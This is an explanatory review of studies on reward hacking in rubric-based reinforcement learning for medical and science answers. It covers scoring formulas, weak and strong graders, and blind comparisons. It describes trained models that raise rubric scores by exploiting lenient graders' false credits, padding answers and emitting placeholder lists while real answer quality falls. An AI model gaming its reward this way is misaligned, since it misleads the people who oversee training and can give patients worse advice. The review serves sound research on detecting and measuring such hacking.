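# Reward hacking in rubric-based reinforcement learning for medical and scientific answers

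## How rubric scores are used to train models, and what gaming them means

Rubric-based reinforcement learning trains language models on questions that have no answer key. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one question. A second model, the grader, marks each answer against the rubric, and the weighted marks become the reward that training tries to increase. Reward hacking occurs when the reward rises while the quality it is meant to measure falls. Two 2026 studies document this in detail: *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, from the data company Scale AI, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, from ByteDance. In medicine, both found that models earned more rubric points after training, with answers several times as long, but that judges who did not have the rubric mostly preferred the answers from before training.

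Reinforcement learning has worked best for language models on tasks where a program can check the result, such as by comparing a math answer with a known one or running tests on code. A reply to a patient cannot be checked in these ways. Two good replies may have few sentences in common, and an accurate reply can still omit an important warning or place it too late. Open science questions present the same problem when the explanation matters as well as the conclusion.

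One way around this is a reward model, a network that learns from many human comparisons which of two answers people prefer. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, another Scale AI paper, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) objected that such models reward surface features like length and formatting, and need a great many comparisons. They proposed rubrics as a middle ground between an answer key and a general preference. Formally, an answer key is a rubric with one criterion of weight 1, which an answer either meets or doesn't. Adding criteria extends the same method to questions where a correct answer has several parts, and anyone can check afterwards which criteria an answer met.

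### One training step

A training step begins with a question, such as a parent's message about a feverish, drowsy child. The model being trained sees the question but not the rubric, and writes a batch of answers, sixteen in the Scale AI runs and eight in the ByteDance ones. The answers differ because sampling involves chance. The training grader, the model whose marks supply the reward, then receives the question, an answer and the rubric, and marks each criterion as met or not met. The grading instructions of Mahmoud and colleagues are strict as written. A criterion with several parts counts as met only if the answer includes all of them, although it need not include every example listed after "such as". Where a criterion describes a fault, the grader reports only whether the fault is present, and the formula applies the deduction.

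The formula in that study turns the verdicts into a number between 0 and 1:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the grader marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. An answer gets a criterion's weight if it has the good feature or avoids the fault that the criterion describes.

Suppose the rubric for the feverish child has four criteria: the answer urges immediate medical attention (weight 5), names two possible causes (3), gives advice on hydration (2), and recommends an unsafe drug (−5). Without their signs, the weights add up to 15. An answer that only urges immediate medical attention earns 5 for that and 5 for avoiding the drug, for a score of 10/15. An answer that names two causes and gives hydration advice, but doesn't urge medical attention, earns 3 for the causes, 2 for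 hydration and 5 for avoiding the drug, also 10/15. The two answers score the same, although only the first tells the parent that the child needs immediate care.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calculates the score slightly differently. It adds the signed weights of all criteria met, divides by the total of only the positive weights (here 10), and clips the result to between 0 and 1. The table gives both scores for five possible answers.

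| Answer | Mahmoud and colleagues | *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* |
|---|---|---|
| Referral, causes, hydration, no unsafe drug | 15/15 | 10/10 |
| Referral only | 10/15 | 5/10 |
| Everything except the referral | 10/15 | 5/10 |
| Referral, causes, hydration, and the unsafe drug | 10/15 | 5/10 |
| An empty reply | 5/15 | 0/10 |

The two scores use different numbers but rank the answers in the same order. For any one question, the second score is the first one shifted and stretched, except at the cut-off. For example, an answer containing only hydration advice and the unsafe drug totals −3, so it gets zero, the same as an answer containing only the unsafe drug. Under both scores, the dangerous answer in the fourth row ties with the two above it.

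Both studies then use these rewards to train the model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO measures how far each answer's reward is above or below the average for all answers to the same question, relative to the spread of rewards in that group. It then adjusts the model's parameters to make the wording of above-average answers slightly more probable and that of below-average answers slightly less probable. If the five answers in the table made up one group, their average reward would be 10/15. GRPO would reinforce the complete answer and discourage the empty reply. The other three answers, including the one with the unsafe drug, would score exactly the average, so GRPO would neither reinforce nor discourage them.

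If every answer in a group gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that group, however good or bad the answers are. The update uses one score per answer rather than the separate verdicts on each criterion, so it makes the whole answer more or less likely. If a long answer outscores its group by meeting one more criterion, its padding becomes more likely along with the sentence that met the criterion.

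The step then repeats with other questions. Mahmoud and colleagues train on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science questions in separate runs, going through each set five times. The ByteDance runs take 300 steps with 64 questions each and eight answers per question, or about 150,000 graded answers. At that volume the grader's price matters, so cheap graders are common. The training runs that compare a weak grader with a strong one give evidence on how often cheap graders err.

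Training settings outside the rubric also affect the model. The Scale AI runs include a small penalty for drifting away from the starting model and stop every answer at 2,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The ByteDance runs have no drift penalty by default. They allow 8,192 tokens, but answers longer than 4,096 lose a growing amount of reward, up to 0.5 at the limit. An answer can therefore run to several pages before it loses any reward for length.

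### Where the rubrics come from

The evidence rests on three collections of rubrics, and physicians wrote only one of them.

*Rubrics as Rewards* uses rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. A language model (GPT-4o for medicine, o3-mini for science) wrote the criteria for each question, using the question and a reference answer from an existing dataset. The models were instructed to write 7 to 20 criteria per question, and the average was 7.5. Each criterion has a label (essential, important, optional or pitfall) and a numerical weight. In one medical example, a patient's blood has become dangerously acidic. The rubric gives the top weight of 5 to applying the right dosing formula and to recommending about 150 milliequivalents of bicarbonate in the first four hours, and a weight of 4 to explaining why the first dose should be only a partial correction.

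Gunjal and colleagues tried two ways of turning such a list into a reward. In explicit aggregation, the grader marks each criterion separately, and the reward is a weighted sum of the marks, with weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfalls. In implicit aggregation, the grader reads the whole list along with the answer and returns a single rating from 1 to 10, weighing the criteria itself. Implicit aggregation did somewhat better overall in their tests, and on the medical benchmark HealthBench it beat a plain 1-to-10 rating without a rubric by up to 31 per cent in relative terms. They described the fixed sum as easier to interpret but sometimes brittle, and most later work has kept it.

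The instructions to the rubric-writing model ask for pitfalls worded as faults ("Does not mention …"), with a weight of −1 or −2. In training, however, Gunjal and colleagues gave pitfalls a positive weight, reasoning that each is phrased as something the answer avoids. Their two printed samples are worded inconsistently. The medical pitfall describes a fault, the failure to mention the risks of overcorrection, while the science pitfall describes the absence of one. If a grader takes both literally, a positive weight rewards the medical fault, and a negative weight penalizes a science answer for avoiding the fault.

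*RubricHub* is larger and more elaborate. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), mainly at the car maker Li Auto, assembled about 110,000 questions, 27.1 per cent of them in medicine and another 27.1 per cent in science, and produced the rubrics in three stages. First, several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, draft criteria in parallel from the question, a reference response and a set of principles for good rubrics. Second, the drafts are merged, with duplicates removed and conflicts resolved. Third, a model compares two high-scoring answers and adds stricter criteria to tell an excellent answer from an exceptional one. Medical questions have more than 30 criteria on average. Both 2026 studies of reward hacking trained models on RubricHub's medical rubrics. For science, Mahmoud and colleagues again used RubricHub's criteria, while the ByteDance study used those of Gunjal and colleagues.

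In one sample, a patient some weeks out from ankle surgery asks why their right foot turns red when it is on the floor. The rubric gives ten points for listing warning signs that need urgent attention. It also gives five points for saying that physical therapy will improve the circulation and five for suggesting that the patient alternate between raising and lowering the leg. An answer that lists only the warning signs can therefore tie with one that omits them and makes the other two points, as in the invented example above.

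Li and colleagues train with positive weights only. When they added penalties, the HealthBench score of their 14-billion-parameter model fell from 66.2 to 63.2, and they attribute the drop to the grader's poor accuracy in judging negative criteria. The Scale AI data also contain no negative weights, so the second half of the reward formula is unused in those runs. An answer that includes an unsafe drug loses points only if some criterion rewards leaving it out.

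OpenAI's HealthBench consists of 5,000 medical conversations with about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians. *RubricRAG* (2026), a paper on generating rubrics automatically, used it as a benchmark because it has many rubrics written by human experts. Researchers mostly use HealthBench to test trained models, but Gunjal and colleagues also used part of it for training. A model they trained on the physicians' rubrics scored 34.8 per cent on held-out conversations. Machine-written rubrics worked at least as well when the model writing them had a good reference answer (35.9 per cent), but worse when it had none (32.0 per cent).

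HealthBench also has a smaller set of 34 criteria that physicians agreed on and that apply across many conversations. One of them concerns whether an emergency referral stands out or is buried in text. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls the score on the question-specific criteria "coverage" and the score on the consensus criteria "appropriateness". The consensus criteria are not used in its training.

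### Reward hacking, and two ways it can arise

Li and colleagues raised a 14-billion-parameter model's HealthBench score from 22.8 to 69.3, above the 67.2 they list for GPT-5. Accuracy, completeness and communication quality all rose together during training, so they concluded that the model had improved broadly rather than over-optimising a single dimension. But these are all rubric scores, and if rubrics in general fail to detect a defect, every score can rise while the defect grows.

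Mahmoud and colleagues define reward hacking as a model increasing the reward it is trained on while moving away from the quality that the reward should represent. The term describes an outcome and does not imply that the model planned it, since repeated small training updates toward whatever scores well are enough to cause it. The training reward alone cannot reveal the problem. Detecting it requires a second measure, closer to what people want from an answer, and evidence that the two measures diverge.

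The concern is older than rubrics. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied it for reward models in their 2023 paper *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, now a standard reference on what happens when training optimizes a proxy for quality too heavily.

With rubrics, the stand-in can fail at two points. The first is grading, where the grader may credit something the answer doesn't contain. Suppose an answer to the parent of the feverish child names two causes, gives hydration advice, avoids the unsafe drug and adds "see a doctor if this does not improve". Read strictly, the answer lacks the urgent referral and scores 10/15, but a lenient grader accepts the added sentence as a referral and awards 15/15. The rubric was adequate, but the grader misapplied it. Training will make such sentences more common, because they are easier to produce than a correct judgement that the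 case is urgent.

The other fault remains even with a perfect grader. A short answer that opens with the referral and a very long one that reaches it in the last paragraph both correctly earn 15/15. An invented statistic in the long answer loses no points, since no criterion covers it. *Rubrics as Rewards* contains a real example, a science question that asks how "immulcifiers" affect solubility. The word does not exist and is presumably a garbled "emulsifiers", but the model that wrote the rubric repeated it and gave a weight of 4 to explaining what immulcifiers do. A perfect grader will give those points to a confident explanation and not to an answer that only points out that the term is meaningless.

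Mahmoud and colleagues separate the two faults by changing one thing at a time. They look for grader error by having three stronger models mark the same answers again, with the questions, rubrics and formula unchanged, so any difference in score must come from the graders. They look for a gap in the rubric by having the same strong models compare answers from before and after training, once with the rubric and once without it. If their verdict changes, weak grading is unlikely to be the reason. Both comparisons rely on language models as the better standard, and the researchers treat their panel as a stronger reference rather than as the truth.

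*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* divides the second fault into two kinds. A rubric can lack an important criterion, as with the invented statistic, and then it needs new criteria. It can also include every important criterion but combine them badly, as with the missing referral, which points earned elsewhere offset. Fixing that requires a new way of combining the existing criteria.

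## Training runs that compare a weak grader with a strong one

Grader error is the easier of the two faults to test, because researchers can swap the grader and leave the rest of the training alone. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, in four separate runs. Two runs used medical questions and two used science questions, with a weak grader in one run of each pair and a strong grader in the other. All other settings were identical, so any difference between the two runs in a subject comes from the grader or from chance. Chance is a serious possibility because the researchers ran each combination only once, as each run occupied sixteen H100 chips for about a day and a half.

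### Choosing the two graders

To pick the graders, the researchers had seven candidates mark the starting model's answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science questions. They compared each mark with the majority vote of the reference panel (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). The table shows six of the candidates. "False" is the percentage of all marks where the grader gave credit and the panel majority did not, and "missed" is the reverse.

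| Grader | Agreement: medicine | Agreement: science | False: medicine | False: science | Missed: medicine | Missed: science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 92.1 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.0 | 90.4 | 7.7 | 8.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5-nano | 89.4 | 84.8 | 7.7 | 13.0 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 75.8 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 6.8 | 4.4 |
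| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 67.5 | 37.1 | 31.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The weak grader was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model also from OpenAI that costs considerably more to run. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel 92.1 per cent of the time, not far below the 95 to 97 per cent at which each panel member agrees with the other two.

GPT-4o-mini's 83 per cent agreement overstates how reliable it is as a grader for training. The starting model fails most criteria, so most marks are rejections, and false credits are a much larger share of credits than of all marks. Suppose the panel accepts 30 of every 100 criteria, which is roughly the share of points it gives the starting model. In medicine, GPT-4o-mini would wrongly reject about 7 of those 30 and wrongly credit about 10 of the other 70, so about 31 per cent of its credits would be false. In science, the figure would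 be about 44 per cent. The same calculation for GPT-OSS-120B gives 15 per cent in medicine and 17 per cent in science.

These error rates describe answers written before training. Training moves the answers toward whatever the grader credits, so a grader that is accurate on ordinary answers may be less accurate on answers from a model it has helped train. Later work still selects graders in much the same way. *Eat Your Precision* (2026), which cites the Scale AI findings as a reason to choose a grader carefully, compared five candidates with the majority vote of three newer models (GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5) on 40 answers, all from the model before training.

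### Measuring false credit as it grows

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues had the current checkpoint answer the same 300 test questions. The training grader and all three panel models marked the answers. A criterion is newly credited if the training grader marks it as met now but did not at the previous checkpoint. The researchers call a new credit incorrect if all three panel models mark the criterion as not met. The exploitation rate is the incorrect share of the newly credited weight:

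$$E_t=\frac{\sum_{c\in C_t} w_c\, r_c}{\sum_{c\in C_t} w_c}$$

Here $C_t$ is the set of criteria newly credited at checkpoint $t$, across all test questions. Criterion $c$ has weight $w_c$, and $r_c$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects the criterion and 0 otherwise.

In the example of the feverish child, the training grader might begin to credit three criteria between steps 200 and 225: the urgent referral (weight 5), the two possible causes (3) and the hydration advice (2). The answer includes the hydration advice, and the panel accepts it. The answer names one cause and only hints at another, which one panel model accepts and two reject. Instead of an urgent referral, it tells the parent to see a doctor if the child doesn't improve, and all three panel models reject that. A credit counts as incorrect only if all three reject it, so 5 of the 10 newly credited points are incorrect and the exploitation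 rate is 50 per cent. If a majority were enough, the credit for the two causes would also be incorrect and the rate would be 80 per cent.

Mahmoud and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds because they require the panel to be unanimous. This holds only if the panel's rejections are correct. Three strict models can all be wrong at once, although on a separate set of answers, human experts' marks agreed more closely with the panel's marks than with GPT-4o-mini's.

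The rate also counts each lasting error only once. If the grader wrongly credits the referral at step 225 and again at step 250, the second credit isn't counted because it isn't new, but the model still receives the five points. The number of false credits can therefore grow while the rate stays level.

Some new credits arise by chance, because the model writes a fresh answer at each checkpoint and graders don't always mark the same answer the same way twice. *Rubricon* (2026), a paper on generating rubrics automatically, reports that GPT-5 mini's verdicts agreed on 97.2 per cent of criteria over eight repeated markings. The remaining 3 per cent is small compared with the total number of criteria, but less so compared with the number that change between neighbouring checkpoints. The criteria that a grader marks inconsistently are probably also ones it often gets wrong. These chance credits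 should be present from the start of training, so the change in the exploitation rate over training is better evidence than its level.

### What happened during training

With GPT-4o-mini, the weak grader, the exploitation rate rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. By the end of the medical run, nearly two thirds of the newly credited weight was for criteria that all three panel models rejected. With GPT-OSS-120B, the strong grader, the rate stayed between 15 and 21 per cent in medicine and between 19 and 28 per cent in science, with no upward trend. These rates are not far above the 15 and 17 per cent expected from the strong grader's ordinary errors in the rough calculation above, so there is little sign that the model learned to seek out that grader's mistakes. With the weak grader, the rate was already above the level expected from ordinary errors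 at the first checkpoint, and it kept rising.

The weak-grader runs improved the answers for a while, at least by the rubric's standard. In medicine, the panel's score, which counts a criterion only if all three models accept it, rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. In science, it rose from 0.30 to 0.36 and ended at 0.35. GPT-4o-mini's own score kept rising throughout, so the training reward alone gave no reason to stop, although a signal computed from the model's own probabilities changed direction at about the right time to stop. Answers also grew more under the weak grader, to 4.1 times their original length in medicine and 2.4 times in science, compared with 2.8 and 1.6 times under the strong grader.

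Part of the explanation may be how GRPO handles a rare false credit. Suppose that sixteen answers to one question all deserve 10/15, and the grader wrongly gives one of them 15/15. The group's average is then 10.3/15 and its standard deviation 1.2/15. The overscored answer is about 3.9 standard deviations above the average, and each of the others is about 0.26 below it. A false credit worth only one point would have the same effect, because GRPO divides by the spread of the group's scores, and here the grader's mistake causes all of the spread. *Designing Reward Signals for Portable Query Generation* (2026), a study of models that write job-search queries, offers this kind of amplification as a possible reason why one GRPO-trained model scored slightly below a model trained only on examples.

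Larger models were just as prone to the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run on the 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of the same model, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. At all three sizes, the exploitation rate began near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 percentage points. The panel gave the larger models higher scores, but GPT-4o-mini's final scores were similar for all three sizes. They did not repeat the strong-grader run at the larger sizes.

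### HealthBench as an outside check

The panel marks answers against criteria from RubricHub, which also supplied the training rubrics. For a more independent test, the researchers ran the medical checkpoints on a fixed sample of 1,000 HealthBench conversations, and GPT-4.1 marked the answers against physician-written criteria. The table gives the HealthBench scores for both medical runs and the panel's score for the weak-grader run.

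| Training step | Weak grader: panel's score | Weak grader: HealthBench | Strong grader: HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.246 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 50 | 0.299 | 0.245 | 0.245 |
| 100 | 0.332 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.365 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 300 | 0.369 | 0.282 | 0.317 |
| 350 | 0.379 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.360 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

At step 50 the choice of grader has made no difference. The weak-grader run then peaks at 0.293 at step 200 and falls to 0.277, while the strong-grader run rises to 0.319 and ends at 0.316. Mahmoud and colleagues report that the weak-grader run lost 25 per cent of its gain, but their published scores imply 19 per cent (0.015 out of 0.078). The model trained with the weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, still ends well above the starting model, with about 62 per cent of the strong-grader run's improvement.

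The decline in HealthBench score after step 200 supports the panel's verdict that the credit GPT-4o-mini gave later in training did not correspond to better answers. This evidence is separate from the panel's, since HealthBench uses different questions, criteria and grader. But HealthBench also grades with rubrics, so its score can rise while a quality that rubrics tend to neglect, such as brevity, declines. It can reveal an omission in the training rubrics only if its own physicians covered what was missing. The strong-grader run could therefore score well on HealthBench even though judges without the rubric preferred the starting model's answers.

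### Other runs with weak graders

The divergence has since appeared in newer models. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on RubricHub's medical and science questions, again with GPT-4o-mini as the training grader. They propose a remedy, but they also ran the standard training without it. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the same answers to questions from outside the training set. The medical set was 1,000 difficult HealthBench conversations, and the science set was 368 questions from ResearchQA, a collection of scholarly questions. Sonnet costs at least twenty times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, so the researchers could afford it for periodic checks but not for training.

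In medicine, both graders' scores for the 8-billion-parameter model rose until about step 240. Sonnet's score then peaked at 31.2 per cent and declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72 per cent. The gap between the two scores widened from 29 to 44 points. In science, Sonnet's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. By then the model's answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit.

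Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in the grader could not produce this pattern, because it would move a whole curve up or down without making one curve fall as the other rises. They concede that the argument doesn't cover a bias that changes with the answers, for example if Sonnet marked the new style of answer too harshly. The placeholder lists make such a bias less likely to explain the whole decline.

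Their breakdown by criterion also shows that GPT-4o-mini's errors were mostly lenient. At step 600, it accepted 41.5 per cent of the medical criteria against Sonnet's judgement and rejected 2.5 per cent that Sonnet accepted. In science the figures were 43.4 and 0.1 per cent. In the Scale AI test on answers from before training, GPT-4o-mini's medical errors were more evenly split, with 10.3 per cent false credits and 6.8 per cent missed ones. The two studies used different models, questions and reference graders, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But the pattern is what one would expect, because training against a fallible grader discourages answers that the grader undervalues and reinforces those it overvalues.

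Model size mattered more in Yang and colleagues' experiment than in the Scale AI repeats. Over steps 400 to 600, the share of medical criteria that GPT-4o-mini accepted and Sonnet rejected averaged 40 per cent for the largest model, 47 per cent for the middle one and 58 per cent for the smallest. The measures differ, however, because Yang and colleagues count all false credits at a given moment, including any that the model received before training, while the exploitation rate counts only new ones. They also had no run with a strong training grader, so their experiment repeats the divergence but not the comparison between weak and strong training graders.

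Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) found a less clear pattern in *Judging the Judges*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues with five different graders, keeping everything else the same. Each grader read the whole rubric and gave each answer one overall rating, without marking the criteria separately. On the English-language part of HealthBench, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini as grader scored 33.9 per cent, narrowly ahead of the other four. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B scored 32.2 per cent, and the starting model scored 25.7 per cent.

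This appears to contradict the Scale AI result, but GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench test, so the model trained with it was tested by the same grader. When Liu and colleagues re-marked the same answers with GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from a different family, the score for the GPT-4o-mini run dropped to 30.8 per cent. The score for the DeepSeek-V3.1 run changed little, from 33.8 to 33.2 per cent. The table of re-marked runs omits GPT-OSS-120B, so the pairing that matters most for the Scale AI study was not independently checked.

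The runs were also short, with 6,400 graded answers each over 100 steps, whereas a Scale AI medical run used about a million (12,519 questions, five passes, sixteen answers each time). In the Scale AI runs, too, the choice of grader made no difference to HealthBench scores in the first 50 steps, so a weak grader may be good enough for brief training and cause harm only later.

Two other results from these runs suggest that weak graders don't explain every problem. When Liu and colleagues capped test answers at about 1,000 tokens, 97 per cent of the answers from the GPT-OSS-120B run hit the cap, against 43 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. This is the opposite of the Scale AI pattern, in which answers grew less with the strong grader. On 132 HealthBench conversations about emergencies, all five trained models scored 1 to 6 points below the starting model. The sample is small, but a loss that appears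 with every grader is more likely to come from the rubrics or the training than from one grader's leniency.

### Three kinds of grading error

Mahmoud and colleagues also classified the 53,447 cases in the four main runs in which the training grader gave false credit. For each case, GPT-5.4 received the criterion, the training grader's reason for accepting it and the panel's three reasons for rejecting it, then wrote one sentence on what the training grader had failed to enforce. The researchers derived three kinds of error from these sentences, and a smaller model, GPT-5.4-nano, assigned each case to one of them.

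In 36.0 per cent of cases, the grader marked a compound criterion as met when the answer satisfied only part of it. For example, a criterion might require the answer to tell a patient to stop taking metformin before a scan with contrast dye and to restart it only after a kidney test. The answer says to stop the drug but never mentions the test, and the grader still marks the criterion as met. In most of these cases, the answer misses one of several joined requirements, as here. In a few, it falls short of a required count, such as by listing two symptoms when the criterion asks for three. Both kinds of error broke an explicit rule in the graders' instructions.

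RubricHub's compound criteria make this error more likely. Yang and colleagues reprint its rubric for a question about the age at which children typically get a common elbow injury. One criterion gives a single mark for a separate section that has a specified title and says both that the injury is much less common after age 5 and that it is very rare after age 7. The annotation rules in *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) require experts to split criteria joined by "and" into separate items. If the metformin criterion were split into two items of equal weight, the incomplete answer would correctly earn half the points.

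A further 34.6 per cent of cases involve implied content that the grader treats as stated. For example, a biology rubric might require an answer to state that an enzyme loses activity at high temperatures because heat unfolds the protein. If an answer says only that the enzyme works best at 37 °C, a reader who knows the subject can infer the rest, and the grader gives credit as if the answer had stated it. The taxonomy also puts an answer in this category if it states that activity falls but omits the unfolding, because the claim lacks its required explanation, though this could equally be classed as a half-met compound criterion.

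Loose matching accounts for the remaining 29.4 per cent. A criterion might require a warning that spironolactone taken with an ACE inhibitor, a common blood-pressure drug, can raise potassium to dangerous levels. The answer warns that the two medicines can interact and recommends regular blood tests, but doesn't mention potassium. The grader accepts it because it is on the right topic. Less often, the answer names a different danger, such as low blood pressure, and the grader treats it as equivalent.

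Liu and colleagues found a more extreme case in their training logs. The question was whether doctors may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. The rubric required a clear statement that they should not, but the answer argued that doing so could be justified. GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99 out of 5, while a DeepSeek model gave it 1.96. GPT-4o-mini and another grader both rated 25,600 training answers. They disagreed strongly on about a quarter of them, and GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating in 99.6 per cent of those cases.

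In the Scale AI runs, GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of the three kinds were nearly the same for both graders. The proportions also barely changed between medicine and science or during training. Mahmoud and colleagues infer that the errors reflect basic limits of marking against rubrics more than the weaknesses of a particular model. On this view, a better grader makes the same kinds of mistake less often, and longer training produces more of these mistakes but no new kinds.

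The similarity could instead come from the rubrics, which were the same for both graders. If many RubricHub criteria are compound, any grader that makes mistakes will make many of them on compound criteria, whatever its particular weaknesses. To tell these explanations apart, one would need to know how often each grader errs on each type of criterion, not just the mix of errors.

The method of classification may also have made the proportions look more similar. GPT-5.4 worked from the graders' explanations without seeing the answer, and was told not to mention the topic or any medical content. The resulting sentences are very general. In the published examples, "accepted broad plausibility" describes a grader that mistook one concept for another, and "accepting broad plausibility" describes one that inferred an unstated claim. A model sorting such sentences could report similar proportions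 for two graders with quite different faults. GPT-5.4 was also on the panel whose rejections defined the errors, so it was explaining why other graders were wrong to disagree with it.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the related criticism that earlier work documents graders' flaws but overlooks what causes them. It instead proposes planting known biases in a grader and observing how a model learns to exploit them during training. Researchers then know the fault before training starts and don't need another model to diagnose it, though a planted bias may not behave like the errors graders make on their own.

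## Trained and starting models compared without the rubric

A stronger training grader keeps the reward close to what the rubric asks for, but a high rubric score doesn't guarantee a good answer. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore compared the starting model's answers to 500 questions with those of the final model from the medical run with the strong grader. The reference panel judged each pair of answers with the question's rubric and again without it.

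Without the rubric, each judge is given the question and the two answers, labelled only A and B. It rates both from 1 to 7 for completeness, factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety, and justifies each rating in a sentence or two. It then gives each answer an overall rating, which need not be the average of the other five. Each judge rates every pair in both orders, and the researchers average the two sets of ratings, because judges tend to favour the answer that comes first. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for testing judge models, found this tendency for every criterion and language it covered.

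### Opposite verdicts on the same answers

With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8 per cent of questions. Without it, the panel preferred the starting model's answer on 78.4 per cent. These headline figures fit a count over all 500 questions (429 and 392). The paper's appendix also gives a breakdown by majority vote, which leaves out every question where either verdict was a tie. That leaves 432 questions:

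| | Without rubric: starting model preferred | Without rubric: trained model preferred |
|---|---|---|
| With rubric: starting model preferred | 51 | 8 |
| With rubric: trained model preferred | 304 | 69 |

On these 432 questions, the panel chose the trained model 86.3 per cent of the time when it had the rubric, and the starting model 82.2 per cent of the time when it didn't. It chose the same model both times on only 120 questions. On 304, or 70 per cent, it switched from the trained model with the rubric to the starting model without it. This reversal was more common, at 76 per cent, on the 255 questions where the three judges were unanimous in both rounds, so narrow two-to-one votes don't explain it.

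The ratings show where the trained model lost. The last column gives the changes on HealthBench.

| Dimension | Starting model | Trained model | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
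| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Only completeness improved on the training-style questions. Conciseness fell by almost three points on a seven-point scale, by far the largest change, while safety stayed nearly the same.

Gemini 3 Pro was the harshest of the three judges, rating the trained model 0.58 higher than the starting model on completeness but 1.39 lower overall. Claude Opus 4.6 was the mildest, rating it 1.27 higher on completeness and 0.74 lower overall. GPT-5.4's overall rating fell between the two. Individually, the judges preferred the starting model on 68 to 73 per cent of questions. The panel's figure is higher than any single judge's because it was decided by majority vote, so one judge's disagreement didn't change the result.

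The trained model did less badly on HealthBench than on the RubricHub questions. Among 718 HealthBench conversations without ties, the panel preferred the trained model on 68 per cent when judging with the physicians' rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 57 per cent when judging without them. The panel switched from preferring the trained model with the rubric to preferring the starting model without it on 33 per cent of conversations, compared with 70 per cent of the RubricHub questions. HealthBench's physician-written rubrics may partly explain the difference, but the answers also grew less, to 1.7 times their original length compared with 2.8 times on the RubricHub questions, so the judges had less padding to object to.

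In *Eat Your Precision*, a different group replicated the Scale AI comparison. They trained the same starting model on the same medical rubrics with another grader, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then reused the Scale AI judge prompt with GPT-5.4 as the only judge. The trained model won 10.6 per cent of comparisons with the starting model on RubricHub's medical questions and 22.1 per cent on HealthBench. Both win rates are lower than in the Scale AI run, and the trained model again did less badly on HealthBench.

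### How much the stronger grader helped

Mahmoud and colleagues also report the change in overall rating for all four of their main runs. The table shows it alongside the growth in answer length.

| Run | Answer length, relative to the starting model | Change in overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak grader | 4.1 times | −2.26 |
| Medicine, strong grader | 2.8 times | −0.95 |
| Science, weak grader | 2.4 times | −1.65 |
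| Science, strong grader | 1.6 times | −0.31 |

These ratings seem to come from GPT-5.4 alone, so they shouldn't be mixed with the panel figures above. The paper supports them with a chart of GPT-5.4's verdicts, and the −0.95 for the strong-grader medical run is closer to GPT-5.4's −0.94 than to the panel's average of −1.02.

The strong grader reduced the decline by 58 per cent in medicine and 81 per cent in science, more than the "roughly halves" in the paper's text. Some of the damage in the weak-grader runs therefore came from false credit, which the better grader prevented. But even in the best of the four runs, science with the strong grader, the trained model won only 37.6 per cent of comparisons with its starting model. This deficit is modest and comes from a single training run, so a second run might be closer to even or further from it.

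Length alone doesn't seem to explain GPT-5.4's ratings. Answers grew less in the science run with the weak grader than in the medical run with the strong one, yet their overall rating fell by 0.7 points more. This comparison is rough because the two runs differ in subject as well as grader.

### Blind comparisons in four domains

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* repeats the test with a different starting model (Qwen3-4B), a different training grader and different judges, and adds two domains, dialogue and writing. In each domain, the researchers trained three models that differed only in the random seed and compared each with the starting model on 100 questions. The judges were DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna, neither of which had supplied the training reward.

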